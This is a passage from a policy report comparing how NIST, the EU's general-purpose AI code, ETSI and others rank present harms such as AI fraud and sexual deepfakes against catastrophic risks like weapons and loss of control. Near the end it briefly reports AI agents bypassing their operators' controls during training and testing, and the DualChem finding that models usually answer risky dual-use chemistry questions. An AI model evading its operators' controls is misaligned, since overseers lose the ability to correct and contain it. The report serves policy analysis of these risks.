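The catastrophic level contributes only 0.25 of the mean severity of 2.55, or about a tenth, but it would account for almost all of the expected loss in dollars. If a severe loss is $1 billion and a catastrophic one is only $100 billion, a 15% chance of a severe loss adds $150 million to the expected loss, while a 5% chance of a catastrophic one adds $5 billion, or about 97% of the total. Mean severity is therefore a poor substitute for expected loss, because it understates the importance of rare disasters. The column of catastrophe probabilities is more useful for comparing expected losses.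 False information has a probability of 12.8% there, well below the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

The scale also equates different kinds of harm. A million deaths and a $100 billion loss both mark the start of "catastrophic", which implies a value of $100,000 per death, about a hundredth of the figure American regulators use. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors may not be equally severe, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, also at level 5, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

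None of the ten columns covers sexual abuse or psychological harm as such, so an expert would have to score a fake nude as malicious content, a rights violation or a breach of privacy. UNICEF's estimate of 1.2 million child victims in 11 countries would just reach "severe" in the privacy column, but only if each fake image counts as a breach of the child's privacy.

### How far to trust the probabilities

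The percentages average what experts believed, and Saeri and colleagues say they are not calibrated frequencies. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. The panel may also have been unusually worried about AI, because people could nominate themselves, those who care most about AI risk are probably the most likely to fill in a long survey about it, and each expert rated the risks in their own specialism. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. The panel disagreed most about the chance of a catastrophe, which matters most for expected loss.

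The study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, claims that most established risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The paper supports this with two American sources, one on dam safety and one on the Army Corps of Engineers' guidelines for tolerable risk. The claim is plausible, since few people would accept a dam with a 10% chance of killing a million people. But a regulator who applied the same limit to AI would be relying on an opinion survey, whereas engineers can inspect a dam and study how others have failed.

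Even if the experts are right, weapons and cyberattacks do not automatically outweigh fraud. A 21% chance over five years is equivalent to a constant chance of about 4.6% a year, so a disaster costing $100 billion has an expected loss of about $4.6 billion a year. This is about five times the losses Americans reported from AI fraud, but less than the Consumer Federation's estimate. The disaster would far outweigh fraud only if it cost much more than $100 billion or killed large numbers of people.

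Professional forecasters tend to give lower probabilities than specialists. Saeri and colleagues report tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, while their own panel gave 10% or more for most risks. Most of that difference may come from the definition of catastrophe, because the tournament asked about an event that kills some 800 million people and the panel's threshold was one million. They also describe their results as within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but that allows for a tenfold disagreement, and the forecasting question they cite also uses a different threshold, 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss.

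Saeri and colleagues cite a roughly 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century, which was the median estimate from AI specialists in a forecasting tournament. The tournament's superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave about 0.4%.

A less likely harm can still have a higher expected loss. A 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths is an expected 80,000 deaths. At $10 million per death, that comes to $800 billion, or about $100 billion a year over the eight years from the 2022 tournament to 2030. Even the most sceptical estimate in the range therefore implies an expected loss more than a hundred times the AI fraud that Americans reported in 2025. But this result depends entirely on the 0.01% estimate. If the forecasters had written 0.0001% instead, the expected loss would be about $1 billion a year, roughly the same as reported fraud. No forecaster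 has a track record that could show which estimate is better.

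## How has the US standards institute weighed the two since 2023?

NIST's main AI guidance does not rank harms by expected loss, so NIST has not had to choose between estimates of those losses. In 2024 it listed weapons and fake sexual images side by side and left each company to decide which mattered more. Since 2025 its testing centre has concentrated on national security, which includes hacking but excludes most fraud and sexual imagery. NIST gave little attention to fraud against individuals in either period.

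### Twelve risks in alphabetical order

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed NIST to write a companion to it for generative AI. NIST published a draft in April 2024 and the final version in July. The companion, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is usually called the Generative AI Profile, or NIST AI 600-1, because it shares its main title with the original framework. According to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it suggests more than 200 actions, all of them voluntary.

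The profile covers 12 risks. Each action has tags for the risks it addresses. The table's last column counts the tags on the first 41 actions, which deal with a company's policies, roles and procedures.

| Risk | What it covers, in brief | Tags on the first 41 actions |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 13 |
| Confabulation | False answers that a model gives confidently | 3 |
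| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, encouragement of self-harm or crime | 8 |
| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal information | 5 |
| Environmental impacts | Energy use and carbon emissions | 0 |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, and outputs that are too alike | 9 |
| Human-AI configuration | Relying too much on a system, or growing attached to it | 11 |
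| Information integrity | False or misleading content, including propaganda | 9 |
| Information security | Help with hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves | 11 |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work | 5 |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child abuse imagery and NCII of adults | 5 |
| Value chain and component integration | Poorly vetted data, models or software from suppliers | 9 |

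Weapons come first in NIST's list of 12 risks only because the list is alphabetical. They also have the most tags, 13 against five for abusive imagery, but tag counts are a crude measure of priority. Environmental damage has none, and one action is tagged "civil rights violations", which is not among the 12 risks. The most direct of the 41 actions is for companies to have policies and mechanisms that prevent their systems from generating child abuse images, non-consensual intimate images or other illegal content. The actions on weapons mostly consist of a test, a plan or a policy.

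NIST left the ranking to its readers. It suggests that they keep an up-to-date hierarchy of risks and says they may want to divide their resources according to how severe and how likely each harm is. This makes sense for guidance that has to serve both a bank with a chatbot and a laboratory that designs proteins. But it also gives outsiders little basis for objecting if a photo-editing company gives the lowest priority to harms to the people in the photographs.

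Some of the weighing happened before anyone discussed particular harms, when the public working group that advised NIST limited itself to four topics: governance, provenance data, testing before release, and disclosure of incidents. The suggested actions mainly address those topics. Provenance data can help with deepfakes but not with pathogens. Testing before release suits dangers that would be unacceptable even once. Helping victims afterwards was not one of the four topics, though one suggested action is for companies to set aside time and resources for "recourse".

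### What NIST accepted as evidence

NIST confined the profile to risks that had "an existing empirical evidence base" at the time. It left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems because some risks are unknown and therefore hard to define, and because the science of measuring AI was immature. It said later versions might add some of these risks.

The list omits loss of control, presumably because of this rule. NIST uses the term "human-AI configuration" for people who trust a system too much, distrust it without good reason, or become emotionally entangled with it, not for loss of control.

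NIST kept weapons on its list of risks, although the evidence was thin. Its discussion of them begins "In the future" and cites research in which language models were only minimally more helpful than a search engine for planning a biological attack. NIST seems to have accepted research into a danger as evidence, even where the research found little danger so far. It also noted that specialised tools for designing molecules might help more than chatbots do.

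Fake sexual images easily met the rule. NIST wrote that the websites and apps that make them had moved from niche forums to mainstream online businesses, and that the images disproportionately affect women and sexual minorities. It listed worse mental health, substance abuse and suicidal thoughts among the consequences. It also wrote that synthetic child abuse images take investigators' time away from real victims, a point the Internet Watch Foundation made two years later.

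Fraud has no entry of its own in NIST's list of risks. Under "information integrity", NIST mentions in one sentence, near the end of a discussion of propaganda, that models can help people create fraudulent content to impersonate others. Its nearby example of economic harm is a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which briefly pushed down the stock market. Phishing appears under "information security", in a list with hacking and malware. There was no official American count of AI-related fraud in mid-2024, but the Arup video call had been in the news for months. The omission probably has more to do with how NIST sorted risks than with a lack of evidence. NIST labelled each risk by its outcome, object or source, and a single fraud can fall under several categories, including information integrity and information security.

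### When to stop

In its 2023 framework, NIST told developers to stop if severe harms were occurring or "catastrophic risks are present". In the profile, it changed the second condition to "large-scale risks could occur". This drops the word "catastrophic" but requires less proof, because a risk that could occur need not be present yet. NIST also made the instruction milder. Companies should reconsider how much risk they tolerate and, in a separate action, draw up a plan to halt any system whose risk is unacceptable.

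The phrase "severe harms are actually occurring" describes a nudify app well, but neither action is tagged for abusive content. The plan to halt is tagged for weapons, information security and information integrity. NIST assigned the tags loosely, so this may be an oversight, but a company that searched the profile for its duties on sexual imagery would miss the strongest measure in it.

The profile's protection for whistleblowers has a similar gap. NIST wants companies to protect employees who report that the company has broken the law, poses a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety, or has already caused harm. The wording covers past and future harm equally, but NIST again tags the protection with weapons and dangerous content, and not with abusive imagery.

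### Pressure from both sides

In comments on NIST's drafts, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked for more coverage of severe future risks. The privacy group EPIC and others asked for more on who is being harmed now.

The final profile lists its third risk as "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", but a footnote has "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations". The footnote's version seems to be an older name, from before NIST widened the category to include hateful speech. If so, that revision moved the profile slightly towards present-day harms.

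NIST's guidance on misuse moved the other way between drafts, and specialists in catastrophic risk had good reason to be pleased. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), gained a long appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), which works on pandemics and biological weapons, praised the addition and asked for more, including studies by developers of whether their safeguards work. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed fuller guidance for companies other than the original developer. It also said that several changes matched the center's earlier feedback, though that doesn't prove the feedback caused them, since other commenters may have asked for the same things.

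### Misuse guidance that names both kinds of harm

NIST's AI Safety Institute released the second draft of its misuse guidance, NIST AI 800-1, on 15 January 2025. The guidance is for developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that someone could use to cause serious harm. Its scope explicitly includes both potential future harms, such as help with a biological or chemical weapon, and current ones, such as fake sexual images of children or adults. The earlier profile had only listed both kinds of harm.

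Fraud is again missing from the examples. The draft does count "economic security" as part of public safety, which leaves room for it.

The method would suit fraud and sexual imagery quite well. Before training a model, the developer predicts what it will be able to do by looking at similar models already in use. It then writes "threat profiles", each describing who might misuse the model, what steps they would have to take, which of those steps the model would make easier, and what harm would follow. The developer estimates the likelihood and impact of each profile. Later it tests the model, adds safeguards in proportion to the risk, and watches for misuse after release.

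The Safety Institute's method counts only the "marginal risk", meaning the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. For example, people skilled with photo-editing software could make fake nudes long before generative AI, so the marginal risk of a new image model lies mainly in the extra people who can now make them and the extra images they can make. The institute tells developers to consider the scale, frequency and cost of the malicious activity, and the number of people who might attempt it. Many small harms could therefore weigh heavily in the estimate, even without a single large event.

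However, the guidance covers fewer models than it appears to. The institute took its definition of a dual-use model from Executive Order 14110, which requires at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight image generator, had about one billion. The institute acknowledged in a footnote that many smaller, specialised models can also do harm and that its guidance did not cover them. The guidance therefore lists non-consensual imagery as a harm but leaves out many of the tools that produce it. It would still cover apps built on larger models, and the draft recommends that app stores set terms of service that reduce misuse and monitor for violations.

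The draft guidance also mostly leaves out loss of control. The order's definition includes models that could evade human control through deception, but the draft covers only deliberate misuse and explicitly excludes accidental harms to public safety.

The imbalance is clearest in the appendices. Chemical and biological misuse has a 16-page appendix, while the main guidance is about 21 pages long. Cyber misuse also has an appendix. Sexual imagery and fraud have none, so a developer applying the method to them has to work out the threat profiles and tests alone.

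There are reasonable grounds for this. The institute pointed out that information about weapons may be closely guarded and that developers may lack the expertise to assess the danger. A government can supply people with security clearances, which aren't needed to understand nudify apps. Testing is also difficult because realistically simulating an attacker can be dangerous or unethical. The draft gives generating non-consensual imagery as an example.

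That obstacle was smaller than it seemed, at least for adults. In 2026, Daffalla and colleagues tested face-swap apps with AI-generated pictures of people who do not exist. A NIST appendix on image abuse could have proposed a similar test.

### The report on synthetic content

NIST gave sexual imagery much more attention in a separate document, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4, 2024), which reviews technical ways of tracing, labelling and detecting AI-made content. One of its main sections, about seven pages long, is entirely about preventing AI-made child sexual abuse images and non-consensual intimate images (NCII).

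The section covers measures at each stage, from the training data to the spread of images online. A developer can remove sexual or abusive pictures from the data before training a model, block certain requests from users, and check each picture before the user receives it. Once someone has confirmed that an image is abusive, a computer can calculate a "hash", a short code that lets other sites recognise copies. NIST also discusses provenance data and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

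NIST covers fraud in a few lines, mentioning identity theft, cloned voices used to persuade people to approve payments, and fake faces used to get past the biometric checks at some banks. There is no section on fraud like the one on sexual imagery, although provenance data and detectors could help with both.

NIST wrote that nobody had yet fully examined how well many of these techniques work, and that most might be years away from widespread use on mobile phones. It also warned that a label can create false trust, for example when someone uses a genuine picture out of context.

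The report on synthetic content does not cover weapons or loss of control because its subject is images, audio and text. It refers readers to the other two documents for other risks, as the three were meant to work together. Between them, they gave sexual imagery a category, a place in the scope of the misuse guidance, and a set of technical measures. They gave weapons a category and a detailed method for assessing them. The profile and the report on synthetic content mention fraud briefly, and the misuse guidance does not include it among its examples.

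### From safety institute to standards centre

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the first day of his second term, five days after the second draft of the misuse guidance appeared. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still within NIST.

The Commerce Department presented this as a break with the past. According to *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the department complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". This was an odd description of NIST's guidance, which was voluntary, and the misuse document was still a draft.

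MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, instead described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That was largely right for tests of dangerous capabilities. The centre kept making agreements with developers and examining their models before release. It also kept a partnership with Scale AI that the government had announced in February 2025, before the renaming.

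Synthetic content fared worse. In October 2024, the Safety Institute asked outside researchers for help with the subject and for ideas about where to direct money and staff. It expressed special interest in the risks covered in NIST's report on synthetic content, including non-consensual intimate imagery and fraud (NIST, 2024). The centre's current NIST mission page doesn't mention synthetic content.

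The page lists six tasks. The centre writes guidelines with the rest of NIST and evaluates national security risks, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It compares American AI systems with those of adversaries, and looks for backdoors and malign influence in foreign ones. It represents the United States abroad, where it is meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. It also coordinates with other agencies, including the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence community. The page does not name the FTC, which protects consumers from fraud, though its list of agencies is not exhaustive.

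The remit covers only risks that are both "demonstrable" and matters of national security. The word "demonstrable" alone would favour present-day harms, as the profile's rule about existing evidence did, because few AI risks are easier to demonstrate than fraud or fake nudes. But ordinary fraud is excluded because it is not a national security matter. The more speculative forms of loss of control may also be excluded, because they may not be demonstrable.

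The centre sorts harms more by whom they threaten than by when they occur, so it would be misleading to say that the United States chose future harms over present ones. Hacking, the first of the examples, is a present-day harm. The centre's work plainly covers ransomware gangs that attack hospitals, but it leaves fake investment advisers who take pensioners' savings to others.

### What "super intelligence" means here

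The centre's second name change, to CAISSI in 2026, affected its work less than the first. On 29 September, President Trump signed the order that required the change. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) makes "super intelligence" the official term across the executive branch.

Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intelligence that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Trump's order has no such threshold. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, it defines the term as covering the same technologies as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The official American term can therefore include spam filters and nudify apps.

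The new name is therefore not evidence that NIST has shifted its attention to the dangers of machines smarter than people. "SI" in a NIST document means "AI". The order does not change earlier documents, so the Generative AI Profile keeps its title. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the term, which could change the meaning later. Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

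### What the centre tests

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some unreleased. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it signed new agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover national security research and testing, and allow government staff to test models before and after release, including in classified settings.

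xAI signed four months after Grok had flooded X with sexualised images of women. It is hard to see how the testing that Edwards describes would have caught that. Developers often give the centre models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what the model is capable of. For weapons this is the right thing to measure, because a capability that doesn't exist can't leak. But nobody doubted that Grok could draw a bikini. What mattered was whether xAI had put a working safeguard in place, and a test with the safeguards removed can't answer that.

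The centre's first published benchmark with Scale AI does examine safeguards, though for chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and making compounds. Experts chose questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner, because earlier tests had focused on openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%.

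More troublingly, Scale found that models were no more likely to refuse questions with high risk and low benefit than those with low risk and high benefit. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered.

Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy. A standards body could build the same kind of test for fraud. A request to write a friendly message from a bank, or to imitate a grandson's voice for a birthday greeting, is ambiguous, much as a question about making a compound is. A fraud test would probably be technically easier to build than a chemistry test, because the testers would not need doctorates.

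DualChem also raises the question of how to define uplift. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, wanted to know how much uplift a novice gets from a model. FedScoop describes uplift as the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. The 2025 misuse guidance used a stricter comparison, with the other tools the person could have used. Someone who knows no chemistry gets a great deal of uplift from a chatbot by the first definition, but perhaps very little by the second if a textbook contains the same procedure. A score of 67% on a set of questions doesn't show how much uplift a novice gets under either definition, because it measures the model's knowledge rather than what a novice can do with it.

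NIST has begun to write guidance on how to make such comparisons. On 24 November 2026 it released the first public draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February. Agreed methods would be useful well beyond weapons. The phishing experiments by Heiding and colleagues were effectively uplift studies, though they weren't called that. If developers routinely ran such experiments for fraud, the results, whether low or high, would give standards bodies much better evidence of how much harm a model adds.

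In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

NIST's advisory consortium of outside organisations has moved in the same direction. In May, the consortium had six task groups, and NIST described its focus as innovation and adoption. By October, ExecutiveGov referred to a Task Group 8 on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents, so NIST appears to have added groups since. Containment was among the subjects that the profile's evidence rule excluded in 2024. Real incidents have since supplied the evidence, which partly vindicates the rule but also means that the guidance arrived after the first failures.

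### What remains for deepfakes and fraud

NIST still offers the 2024 report on synthetic content, even after the change in the centre's remit. The report covers how deepfake detectors perform on images, video, audio and text, and how to test both software that works alone and software that assists a human analyst.

NIST's newer work on deception is part of its cybersecurity work. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes three areas of focus: securing an organisation's own AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The article gives larger phishing campaigns and deepfakes as examples of such attacks.

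In this draft NIST gives every security outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3 for each area of focus, a kind of ranking it avoided in the Generative AI Profile. These priorities rank protective measures, not harms, but they show that NIST is willing to rank things when it has a settled framework to work from. Cybersecurity experts have had decades to agree on what a well-defended organisation looks like, while there is no comparable agreement on how to protect a teenager from a classmate with a nudify app.

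The Cyber AI Profile is for organisations with systems to defend. It could help a company like Arup prepare for a fake video call, but it offers much less to someone at home who gets a call in a relative's cloned voice, or to a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered.

Testing AI for safeguards against sexual imagery before the government buys it would also give developers a commercial reason to build those safeguards, even without a new law. NIST reports that the centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI that the government buys. So far, the centre's stated priorities give no reason to expect a test for those safeguards.

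## Where have European, British and international bodies drawn the line?

The EU has mostly dealt with present-day harms and long-term risks in separate documents. Companies that sign its code of practice for the most advanced models must assess the risks of weapons, loss of control, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation. Deepfakes come under a labelling duty, a new ban and a voluntary specification from ETSI. Britain's AI Security Institute studies both weapons and crime. ISO's main AI standards leave the ranking of harms to each organisation that uses them.

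### ETSI's specification on deepfakes

ETSI's TS 104 275, released in October 2026, is the clearest example of a formal standard for a present-day harm. It sets requirements for developers and operators whose systems could produce harmful deepfakes, including those used for identity fraud. Biometric Update's *ETSI releases specification to help mitigate AI deepfake risk* quotes the specification's rapporteur, Alex Cadzow, who blames abusive images and fraudulent product sites on "the misuse of legal and commercially available software".

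ETSI arranged the requirements by five stages in a system's life: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. They include risk assessments, documentation, human oversight, and ways of detecting and responding to misuse. Specific safeguards include content filters, labels and continuous monitoring. For example, the developer of a photo editor might decide at the design stage whether the product needs to alter pictures of strangers, then remove sexual images from the training data during development. It might block certain requests at deployment and watch for new ways around the block during maintenance. At the end of the product's life, it would have to make sure an abandoned version didn't stay online unmonitored.

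ETSI also included test scenarios with pass/fail criteria, which NIST's misuse guidance lacked for sexual imagery and fraud. For instance, a tester could upload a picture of a nonexistent person, ask for a nude version, and record whether the system refuses. A buyer or an app store can write such a result into a contract more easily than a general promise to reduce risk. But a pass doesn't show how often a safeguard fails, and a developer who knows the scenarios can prepare for those and little else.

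The specification will probably be most useful to companies that already want to prevent abuse, since the owner of a nudify site has no reason to apply it. It also has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. Only a full European Standard, which national standards organisations vote on, can become harmonised. TS 104 275 is a Technical Specification, which an ETSI committee can approve by itself.

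The main standard from that committee, Securing Artificial Intelligence, covers attacks on AI systems rather than harm done with them. TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security* describes the standard, EN 304 223, as 13 principles across the same five stages. The principles address threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. According to Wired-Gov, ETSI based the standard partly on the British government's own code for AI cybersecurity, so Britain has helped to shape European standards from outside the EU.

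ETSI published a first report on deepfakes in September 2023 (ETSI, 2023). When it released EN 304 223, it promised a second report applying the standard's principles to generative AI. It published that report in January 2026 as *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (ETSI, 2026). The report covers copyright, misinformation, leaks of confidential data, malicious code, phishing and deepfakes, but has no chapter on weapons or loss of control.

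A table in the report sorts deepfake harms into three unranked groups: psychological harms, such as sexual extortion and bullying; financial harms, such as identity theft and payment fraud; and societal harms, ranging from manipulated elections to damaged international relations. The table has no separate entry for making a fake sexual image of someone, although the text above it describes how traumatic and humiliating such images can be.

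Parts of the report were already out of date when ETSI published it. ETSI wrote that generative AI could not independently create working malware, but five months earlier Anthropic had described a criminal with basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. ETSI also still advises readers to look for typing errors in suspicious emails, though it concedes that some traditional training no longer works.

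European bodies have also written standards against identity fraud, though these standards rarely come up in debates about AI safety. ETSI TS 119 461 covers remote identity checks, in which a customer proves who they are through a phone camera. According to Biometric Update's *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, companies that run these checks for legally recognised services, such as electronic signatures, have until the end of 2026 to complete the required biometric attack tests.

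A fraudster can attack such a check by holding a photograph, mask or screen up to the camera, or by installing software that imitates a camera and feeds a deepfake directly into the system. A check that catches a deepfake shown on a screen may miss the same video fed in directly, so each attack has its own test. An accredited laboratory tests the first under ISO/IEC 19989-3, and a CEN specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers the second. ETSI also requires evidence that the system matches faces accurately, but lets each provider set its own target for false matches in line with good industry practice. These rules protect people from someone who opens an account in their name, but not from someone who uses a cloned voice to persuade them to send money.

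### The EU's four named risks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives most of its attention to catastrophic risks. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which came out in July 2025, four "specified" systemic risks apply to every signatory:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a model makes an attack or accident much easier or much worse.
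- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting what people believe or do, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Fraud fits these categories poorly. An investment scammer who uses AI to hold thousands of long, personalised conversations does much of what the definition of manipulation describes, but it isn't clear that the victims count as a large population. A gang that tries stolen passwords on small firms is not very sophisticated, even if it operates on a large scale.

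Signatories must also draw up their own list of other systemic risks. The Commission's examples include risks to privacy, economic security and the environment, as well as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. A risk belongs on the list only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread widely.

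The first of these conditions excludes most fake nudes, because small, old image generators can make them and the risk is therefore not specific to the most advanced models. xAI had signed this chapter about five months before Grok flooded X with sexualised pictures, and could have argued that drawing a woman in a bikini takes no advanced capability. The wording makes more sense for weapons, where the worry is that a new model can do something older ones couldn't.

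For each risk on its list, a company has to describe how it could come about, test the model, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. The company sets its own levels of acceptable risk but has to justify them. Testers should have access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and enough time to use it (for example, 20 working days). Companies normally also have to bring in qualified outside evaluators. A company that leaves intimate imagery off its list doesn't have to do any of this for that risk.

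The European code's drafters invoked the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and asked companies to consider where capabilities seem to be heading. They could therefore include loss of control before there was much evidence of it, whereas NIST limited itself to risks with existing evidence.

The chapter's chairs, independent experts appointed by the Commission, wrote it assuming that it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or otherwise keep the focus on the most capable models. They also asked for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit and 200 in total to implement the Act, as well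 as a team to follow developments in the most advanced AI. They made no similar request for staff to work on deepfakes, which were outside their subject.

### The fight over the code's drafts

Civil society groups objected to this emphasis from the start. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) complained that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over current risks to fundamental rights that were backed by evidence. It accepted that both likelihood and severity should count, but argued that the drafters had given likelihood too little weight.

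From its first draft, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI divided risks into two tiers, and companies had to assess those in the first. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* reports that the drafters changed their description of the second tier from "additional" to "optional". CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) noted that the first tier left out discrimination and privacy, although the AI Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights. In April 2025, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025) protested to the Commission that the third draft also made measures on child abuse material and intimate images voluntary.

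Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, objected to the main list for a different reason. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, the company argued that the chosen risks would exclude smaller companies and researchers from developing the technology. It also wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the state of AI years ahead.

Critics relied on the part of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk that mentions fundamental rights, and the drafters could rely on the part that limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced capabilities. That limit is a strong reason to keep old harms such as simple fake nudes out of this code. It is a weaker reason to keep out fraud by AI agents that can research and talk to thousands of victims at once, since that does depend on capable models. CDT's word "theoretical" is also harder to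 defend for loss of control now that AI agents have bypassed their operators' controls in training and testing.

The final version gave the critics part of what they wanted. According to the think tank CSET's summary, providers must always assess the four named risks and are also expected to identify others, including risks to fundamental rights. A company must therefore consider intimate imagery when it draws up its list of risks, but may still leave it off.

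### Labels and the ban on nudify tools

The EU regulates deepfakes mainly through other parts of the AI Act, which apply to far more companies than the code does. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake has generally had to disclose it. Companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text must also mark the output so that software can recognise it. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply. A voluntary code that the Commission published in June sets out practical steps for meeting these duties, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

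The EU's labelling duty depends on whether content could deceive people, not on how much harm it does, so the same rule can cover a fake nude of a classmate and a picture of a racetrack. The EU also defines a deepfake more broadly than most people would. *Deep Fakes On Screen* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, gives the example of a photorealistic view of a planned motor-racing circuit, which would probably need a label because viewers might take it for real footage.

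Lawmakers dealt with fake nudes separately. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, argued that the EU needed a ban because its existing rules mainly covered the spread of such images on platforms, not their creation. Governments were already moving towards a ban after the Grok episode. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes*, reported in February that Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia were among the countries in favour. Lawmakers signed the resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 8 July. Its ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

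The ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A company may not put such a system on the market in two situations:

1. Making the material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, needing no significant technical modification, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

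The first rule covers an openly advertised nudify site. The second targets general chatbots and photo tools, and would probably cover most of the face-swap apps that made fake nudes in Daffalla and colleagues' tests.

The ban applies only if the image exposes intimate parts, such as the genitals, breasts or buttocks, or shows sexually explicit activity. Lawmakers specifically excluded partly nude pictures that do neither. Many of Grok's most notorious images showed women in bikinis or underwear, so the ban would apparently not cover much of the episode that prompted it. Other laws may still apply, and the rule for children instead uses the EU's existing definition of abuse material.

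The ban also covers "deployers" who use a system to make such material, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A pupil who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate is therefore a matter for criminal law or the school, while the company behind the app can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

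EU lawmakers consider safeguards adequate if they align with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. A company could offer a pass in the tests in ETSI's specification as evidence, though regulators don't have to accept it. Making child abuse material is a crime even for testers, but the EU ban allows for testing a system's compliance where national law recognises a defence for it.

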